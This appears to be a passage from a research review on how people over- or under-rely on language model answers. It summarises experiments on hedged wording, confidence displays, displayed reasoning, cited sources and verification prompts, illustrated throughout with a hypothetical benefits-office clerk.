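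This ability depended on what people already believed. Across all four experiments, the researchers looked at the first and last chats, where the truth of the adviser's answer did not depend on its record. They estimate that true answers had an advantage over false ones of about 17 percentage points when participants were 90% confident in their own answer, but only about 1 point when they were 50% confident. A claimant usually asks a chatbot about a rule because she doesn't know it, so she is unlikely to notice if the answer is false.

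People's ratings of the adviser sometimes reflected its record better than their choices did. After the first experiment, participants rated the always-wrong adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% had just followed it. This is another case where reliance doesn't match trust, as Lee and See would predict. Their behaviour was somewhat less irrational than it sounds, because these participants were so unsure of their own answers that about 40% would have been expected to switch by chance. But with only two options, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, and the best response is to choose the opposite of its recommendation.

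The experiments have several limits. A model told to defend a falsehood may argue differently from one that makes a mistake without being told to, and no office would keep using a model that was always wrong. Participants earned nothing extra for being right, and the researchers excluded anyone who looked up answers, though a careful clerk would look them up. Each person had only five short chats in one session. The results therefore show that people don't learn a model's reliability from a handful of conversations alone, but they are weaker evidence about someone who has used the same model for a year.

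### Confident and hedged wording

The matched explanations used phrases such as "I am not sure", which lowered people's confidence in doubtful answers. But models don't always use such phrases when they should, and readers of different languages interpret them differently. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) studied both problems in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin.

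GPT-4o and two Llama models answered 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each language, with examples that prompted them to include a phrase expressing certainty or doubt. Native speakers then rated how certain GPT-4o's answers sounded, and classifiers trained on those ratings labelled the Llama answers. Among the answers that sounded very certain, 15% of GPT-4o's were wrong, compared with 39% of the larger Llama model's and 49% of the smaller one's. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it sounded certain, but the Llama models' accuracy didn't differ significantly with how certain they sounded.

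GPT-4o's tone also varied with the language. In Mandarin, 80% of its answers sounded very certain, compared with 53% in German and 42% in English. In Japanese, 59% were hedged. These differences broadly follow how people use the languages. Japanese speakers, for instance, often say "I think" or "maybe" out of convention. But GPT-4o's very certain answers were wrong more often in Mandarin (18%) than in English (11%).

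The researchers showed bilingual participants hard geography questions with only the beginning of a model's reply, such as "I think it's…". Participants chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. They relied heavily on confident replies in every language. They were more likely to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than on its English equivalent, which cancelled out the benefit of the extra hedging in Japanese. Hiding the answer isolates the effect of tone but probably exaggerates it, since readers normally see the answer too.

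A benefits office that serves claimants in several languages can't simply translate its warnings, because "I think you keep your payment" may prompt an English speaker to check, while the same words in Japanese may just sound polite.

Leaving out expressions of certainty does not solve the problem. Rathi and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied on plain answers even more than on ones with words like "definitely". Models rarely express doubt or certainty unless asked, so their usual style may be the one people rely on most.

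Not every study finds that hedging matters. *Judging interactions of a Chatbot* (Kellij and Kerstholt, 2025), an experiment with 606 participants, found that neither stated uncertainty nor human-like language significantly changed trust. One possible explanation is that wording affects what people do with a particular answer more than it affects their general opinion of a chatbot.

### Displayed reasoning

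Many models now show their reasoning, which in principle lets readers check each step. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested how well readers do this. They took 400 everyday moral situations, each with a picture and a short text, and had a model explain step by step whether the behaviour was acceptable. They then edited some of the explanations to omit an important step, contradict an earlier step or include an invented detail. Each of 800 online participants read one explanation, said whether it contained an error, and rated their agreement and trust from 1 to 7.

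| Explanation | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Step omitted | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Since 15.5% of readers reported an error in sound explanations, some of the errors reported in flawed ones were probably false alarms. An omission raised that rate by 24 points and a contradiction by 54. Omissions barely lowered people's agreement with the verdict, which fits the earlier evidence that they are hard to notice. Omissions were also the most common fault in a sample of unedited explanations from six models, and models asked to find the errors missed them more often than other faults.

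The wording of the question may explain part of the difference. Participants had to say whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error". Someone who noticed a missing step could reasonably have answered no, because everything on the page was true.

A confident tone, with words such as "definitely" and "obvious", lowered the odds that a reader would report an error by about 39% compared with a neutral tone. If half of readers reported an error in a neutral explanation, about 38% would do so in a confident one. The estimate includes sound explanations, so a confident tone may make people less willing to report errors in general rather than worse at finding them. The confident tone had no significant effect on agreement or trust, which fits the idea that wording can change people's behaviour without changing their opinion of a system.

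Park and colleagues also found that people who agreed with the verdict were less likely to report an error, and concluded that agreement discourages scrutiny. That is plausible, but people may also disagree because they noticed an error. The experiment shows that this happens, since adding contradictions and invented details lowered agreement.

### From one answer to the next

People can't test a model on every question they might ask it, so they judge from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of these judgments. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 kinds of task, including mathematics, law and moral philosophy.

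For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, their changes followed consistent patterns that a small language model could learn to predict. For example, it predicted that people would revise their estimate after 46% of wrong answers and 32% of right ones.

These patterns work well for predicting what people can do, because people's abilities tend to go together, but they work less well for language models. In one example, a Llama model solved an economics problem about household saving. That made people more confident that it could do a sum with single-digit numbers, but it got the sum wrong. In another, it correctly tracked which positions football players had swapped, then failed on an almost identical question about the same team.

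Because people choose which questions to give a model, a better model can do worse in use. Vafa and colleagues write a model's accuracy in use as

accuracy in use = Σ h(x | f) × t(x)

where h(x | f) is the share of all questions put to model f that are question x, and t(x) is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if not. Suppose Model A can answer only questions about payment rates. Model B can also answer questions about overlapping claims, but not about backdated ones. The clerk sees that A is limited and uses it only for payment rates, so it is right 100% of the time. B's answers on overlapping claims impress her, so she trusts it with backdated claims as well. If she asks it 100 questions of each kind, it is right only 67% of the time. It also gives her 100 more right answers than A, so whether she is worse off depends on how much its 100 wrong ones cost.

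The evidence that this happens with larger models is weak. The researchers used their predictions of people's beliefs to score eight models. GPT-4 scored highest when a wrong answer was no worse than a missed right one. It scored lowest when users needed to be 99% sure, but the scores at that setting ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392. The predictions also imply that people would give each of the eight models, large or small, roughly a 61 to 63% chance of being right on questions it actually got wrong.

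*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) finds that people make such mistakes partly because they judge an AI system by what humans find difficult. They treat a success on a hard task, or a failure on an easy one, as strong evidence of how good the system is overall. In lab experiments, this distorted people's beliefs about the system and could lead to poor decisions about whether to use it. A clerk who sees a model untangle a complicated overlapping claim will naturally assume that it can add up a claimant's weekly hours. If it then gets the hours wrong, she may wrongly conclude that it is useless for overlapping claims too.

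### Why the visible cues are poor guides

Length, tone and orderly reasoning often reflect knowledge when a person writes the answer, but a language model can produce all three without that knowledge.

A cue is useful only if it appears more often with right answers than with wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and sounds confident in 72 of the right answers and 17 of the 20 wrong ones. Of its 89 confident answers, 72 are right, or 81%, so a confident tone should raise a user's estimate of the chance that an answer is right by only one point. If the model sounded confident in only 5 of the wrong answers, 94% of its confident answers would be right, and its tone would be a much more useful cue.

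The clerk could learn which cues to ignore if she soon found out which answers were wrong, but she often won't. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial, dietary or career advice may take a long time to appear and may have other causes. In the benefits office, some errors are also less likely to be discovered than others. If the model wrongly tells a claimant that she qualifies, her application fails and the clerk may hear about it. If it wrongly tells her that she doesn't, she may never apply, and then nobody will discover the error.

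*What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (Bouyzourn and Birch, 2025) surveyed 115 students in the UK. Frequent users trusted ChatGPT more, while those who said they understood how language models work trusted it less. Frequent users may have learned that it suits their tasks, or people who already trusted it may use it more. The students were surveyed only once, so the results can't show which explanation is right.

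### When people do adjust

People respond to errors that are easy to see. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues had 577 people work with an AI system that generated diagrams, and built errors into 10%, 30% or 50% of its output. People who saw more errors used it less. Unlike the chats about sourdough and physics, the experiment gave participants an incentive to choose well, and a person who asks for a diagram can usually see when it is wrong.

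The feedback groups in the adviser experiments adjusted quickly too. In the first experiment, when the always-wrong adviser disagreed with participants, 56% switched to its answer in the first chat but only 35% in the fourth. Those participants saw the right answer moments after choosing, but a clerk who gives a claimant wrong advice might not find out until an appeal months later, after she has passed on hundreds of other answers.

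## What brings trust closer to reliability

A benefits office that can't give its clerks quick feedback can still change how the model words its answers, what clerks see beside them, what clerks must do before accepting an answer, and what they know about the model before using it.

A change that makes people reject more wrong answers is not necessarily an improvement, because they may also reject more right ones. Suppose a clerk uses a model that gets 80 of 100 questions right, and she looks up every answer she doesn't accept.

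| | Right answers accepted, of 80 | Wrong answers accepted, of 20 | Answers looked up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 72 | 14 | 14 |
| A general warning about AI errors | 56 | 10 | 34 |
| Marks on doubtful answers | 74 | 8 | 18 |

The warning makes the clerk look up 20 more answers, of which four are wrong and 16 are right. If she had picked 20 of her 86 accepted answers at random, she would have expected about three wrong ones and 17 right ones. The warning therefore makes her more cautious but not much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Researchers who measured only overreliance would consider it a success, because they would count the four prevented errors and leave out the 16 unnecessary look-ups. The warning may still be worthwhile if errors are very serious, but the marks prevent more errors with fewer look-ups.

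### Measuring appropriate reliance

Chanda and colleagues measured both effects by recording doctors' answers before and after the doctors saw the model's. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) calls switching to a wrong answer over-reliance and failing to switch to a right one under-reliance.

Other experiments don't ask people for an answer before showing them the model's, and only count how often their final answer matches it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that this count includes people who would have given the same answer anyway. This matters less when randomly assigned groups answer the same questions, because a difference between the groups still shows the intervention's effect.

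Neither method suits a long conversation, because a model may give reasons for both options, and a user may accept one sentence of its reply and reject the next. Ibrahim and colleagues propose comparing users' drafts with their final texts, tracking the model's influence from turn to turn, and checking later whether users achieved what they wanted. But a good outcome is weak evidence of good judgement, since a claimant can receive the right payment despite bad advice.

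Planting errors is a more direct method. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) inserted plausible misinformation into a model's replies and measured how much of it influenced people's finished work. An office could do this with practice cases, but it would also need to count the correct statements that clerks rejected.

*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports a drop in reliance, but writing tasks have no answer key, so the drop doesn't show that people judged the AI's help more accurately.

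### Hedged wording

In September 2023, researchers gave 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw replies from Microsoft's Copilot, half of which were wrong. Some replies opened with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group (such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and impersonal for another (such as "It's unclear, but it seems like").

With the first-person hedges, participants got 72.8% of the questions right, compared with 63.9% when no reply contained a hedge. The impersonal hedges raised the figure to 67.9%, which was not a significant improvement. People who had no AI got 74.2% right, and 93% of them searched the web for themselves, compared with 19% of those who saw unhedged replies.

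The hedges also made people doubt correct answers. In each group that saw hedges, the researchers compared questions where the reply had a hedge with questions where it didn't.

| | Final answer right when the model was right, without → with hedge | Final answer right when the model was wrong, without → with hedge |
|---|---|---|
| First-person | 92.2% → 89.2% | 43.6% → 52.0% |
| Impersonal | 94.8% → 83.1% | 32.8% → 48.0% |

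When the model is wrong half the time, both kinds of hedge help slightly more than they harm. But if the model were right 80% of the time and still hedged right and wrong answers alike, and people reacted as they did here, first-person hedges would lower people's accuracy by about 1 point and impersonal ones by about 6. A better model therefore needs to place its hedges more accurately for them to be useful.

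The first-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system, which may discourage developers from adding them. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that when models of the time were prompted to express their confidence, an average of 47% of their confident answers were wrong. The people whose ratings developers used for training also tended to dislike text that expressed uncertainty, so training on such ratings could remove useful hedges. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest changing the rewards to penalise unwarranted certainty.

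### Confidence displays

An interface can show the model's confidence separately from its answer. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested several ways of doing this with 5,151 American adults. Each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about a snake plant, a physics problem or a blood-pressure drug. The answer appeared alone or with a confidence label, a percentage, a speech bubble, source icons, or source icons plus a sentence expressing confidence or doubt.

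The confidence displays had little effect. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence ones at 3.62. Whether the answer was right made about as little difference, even though the wrong drug answer gave a starting dose five times too high. The researchers had assigned high and low confidence regardless of correctness, so the displays misled people as much as they helped them. In real use, a display could do better only if the model's confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

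The initial effects of the displays were small, and participants rated a screenshot instead of making a decision. The differences between the displays also disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right, but this matters less because they no longer needed a hint.

Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users, who disagreed about what a confidence percentage means. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or as how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. An office could reduce the confusion by stating what the number means, for example that about 85 in 100 past answers marked "85%" were right.

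In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the decisions people made with an AI that was right on six questions out of ten. Participants solved visual puzzles or logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw an explanation or the probability the AI gave to each option.

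| | Accepted the AI's right answers | Corrected its wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Logic, model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

On the logic questions, probabilities had the same effect as the general warning in the benefits office. People corrected more wrong answers but accepted fewer right ones, and their accuracy did not improve. With explanations, people corrected more wrong answers and also accepted more right ones. On the visual puzzles, the differences between kinds of support were not statistically significant. Each group had only 20 people, so the exact figures are uncertain.

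The researchers also calculated how accurate the answers would have been if software, rather than people, had used the probabilities. The software would have accepted the AI's answer whenever the most likely option was far enough ahead of the next one, and otherwise kept the participant's answer. Accuracy on the visual puzzles would have been 69.5%, 9 points higher than when people saw the probabilities and decided for themselves. This rule is a form of selective answering. The result suggests that an office with a good confidence score may do better to send low-scoring questions to staff automatically than to show clerks the score and let them decide how to use it. However, nobody tested the rule on a new group.

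### Explanations, contradictions and sources

Explanations worked less well in a larger experiment on factual questions. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 Americans eight questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The model's answer was right half the time, and came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. The last two columns are calculated from the published acceptance rates, and the final one assumes people would behave the same way with a more accurate model.

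| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | People's accuracy, model right 50% of the time | People's accuracy, model right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Without support, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Only sources led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. But sources alone would not be the best choice for a highly accurate model, because people would reject too many of its right answers. If the model were right 90% of the time, people would do better still by accepting every answer.

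Explanations helped with logic questions but not with facts, probably because they made only the logic easier to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer was easier than working it out. A reader can follow a logical argument on the page, but an explanation that cites a population figure doesn't help her find out whether the figure is right. By this reasoning, a benefits answer should quote the rule and show the calculation, so that the clerk can compare the quote with the regulations and redo the calculation.

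Readers can spot contradictions in a model's explanation without outside knowledge. In a study by Kim and colleagues, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose by chance in three questions, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. None of the right answers contained a contradiction, so the study doesn't show whether contradictions would make people reject right answers too. The researchers suggest that software could detect contradictions and highlight them.

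The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but people opened at least one in only 26% of cases, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened any. When the model was wrong, people who opened a source ended up with the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Some of that difference may be due to differences between people who open links and people who don't. Sources also made people more confident in their final answers, even when the model was wrong.

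Links would probably help catch fewer errors in the benefits office. Suppose the model gives 20 wrong answers, and in 14 of them the linked regulation contradicts the answer. If the clerk opens 26% of the links, she will see fewer than four of those contradictions. HalluHard, the benchmark of long answers described earlier, found that even models with web search often cite sources that don't support their claims. The clerk may notice this if she opens the link, but otherwise the link only makes the answer look better supported. A source can also support a claim and be wrong. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) warns that propagandists flood the web with material for AI systems to retrieve.

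### Making people check

If few people open a link to check a claim, an interface can prompt or require them to check. Liao and Sundar tested this in *Chat but Verify* with 477 people who believed they were trying out a new health assistant. In either a chatty or a plainer style, the assistant gave them false information, including the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Each participant saw a small warning icon, an optional button for verifying the information, a verification button they had to click before continuing, or none of these.

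McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that people found the chatty assistant more credible, and that a warning icon alone was not enough to change this. Trust fell only among people who clicked a verification button. Nearly half of those who could choose whether to click it did so. They may have been more doubtful to begin with, but that can't explain the drop in trust among people who had to click.

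Every participant received misinformation, so the experiment didn't measure whether people would still trust accurate information. A button that made people doubt everything would have done just as well. Researchers would need to repeat the test with true health information included to find out whether verification helps people tell true from false. The button also needs a dependable source, because if it used the same model to check its own answer, the model could confirm the error.

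Another approach is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the model's, or to delay the model's answer. Psychologists call these cognitive forcing functions. According to *AI Watchdog*, they reduce uncritical acceptance more reliably than explanations do when each task is a single decision. But in a study where 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, three of them failed, particularly among participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes an earlier finding that the versions that most reduced overreliance were often the ones users found frustrating or cumbersome.

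Answering before reading the model's answer requires no change to the model, but the user has to know enough to form an opinion. An experienced clerk can first decide for herself whether a claimant should keep a payment, then look up the rule if the model disagrees. A claimant who has never heard of the rule can only guess. This step also takes up much of the time the office hoped to save, so it would make sense to reserve it for decisions where an error would have serious consequences.

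### Telling people what the model is good at

Telling people about a model's limitations in advance is easy, but it has had little effect so far. In the skin-lesion experiment by Ventura and colleagues, the introduction given to one of the five groups explained that rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could change the AI's prediction a lot, even though the lesion was the same. How closely this group's ratings of individual predictions matched the AI's performance differed from the group given the least information, but only in about half of the analyses. The introductions explained about 3% of the variation in this match and had no lasting effect on answers to a general questionnaire about trust. Examples of good or bad predictions had hardly any effect. Participants' judgement also didn't improve over 15 cases, during which nobody told them which predictions were right.

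Ventura and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people noticed how good the predictions were, because the set of cases they saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well their trust matched the AI's performance. That seems too generous, because performance differed between sets, so the match would have varied even if everyone had rated every set the same. The set explained only 6.4% of the variation in the ratings themselves.

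Specific information may work better than a general caution. A reliability profile would list a model's measured accuracy on each kind of task. In the earlier example, the benefits model is right on 95% of questions about payment rates and 65% of those about overlapping claims. If the clerk gets 50 of each, she can expect 20 errors, 17 or 18 of them about overlapping claims. She would catch nearly 90% of the errors by looking up the 50 answers about overlapping claims, but only about half by looking up 50 answers at random.

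The closest test of this idea used a conventional classifier, not a language model. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 Americans to predict whether people earned more than $80,000 a year. Four groups saw predictions from an AI that was right 80% of the time. One of these groups also saw how accurate the AI had been for similar people, and another saw the AI's confidence in each prediction. Both kinds of information helped participants judge when to follow the AI, and accuracy for similar people seemed to help slightly more.

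This is encouraging evidence that people can act on such a profile, but the conditions were favourable. Participants learned the right answer after every decision and could earn a bonus of up to $4. For four of the AI's eight errors in the main task, the profile showed misleadingly high accuracy for similar people. Real profiles would have the same problem, since even a category with 95% accuracy contains some errors.

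A language model's profile would be harder to write. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) gave an AI a fixed accuracy on each of three tasks, but acknowledges that a real model's accuracy also depends on the prompt's wording, the context and the user's expertise. Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that benchmark scores mean much to the public and suggest simpler summaries of expected performance. None of these studies tested whether people act on a published profile of a language model. The benefits office could test this by giving the profile to half its clerks and comparing how many of the model's right and wrong answers each group accepts.

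### Effects beyond one session

Most of these experiments gave people a few questions in a single session. An office would need to know whether clerks still open links or read confidence scores after six months, when most of the answers they've checked were right.

Few studies follow users for even a few weeks. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news items were real or fake and discussed their judgements with an AI system. Their performance rose by 21% on average during the sessions with AI, but by the fourth week their unaided performance on new items had fallen by 15.3%. The study is small and concerns news rather than a clerk's own field, but a similar decline among clerks would be worrying because most of the measures above depend on users recognising a wrong answer. An office could check for this by occasionally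 giving its clerks a few cases to decide without the model.
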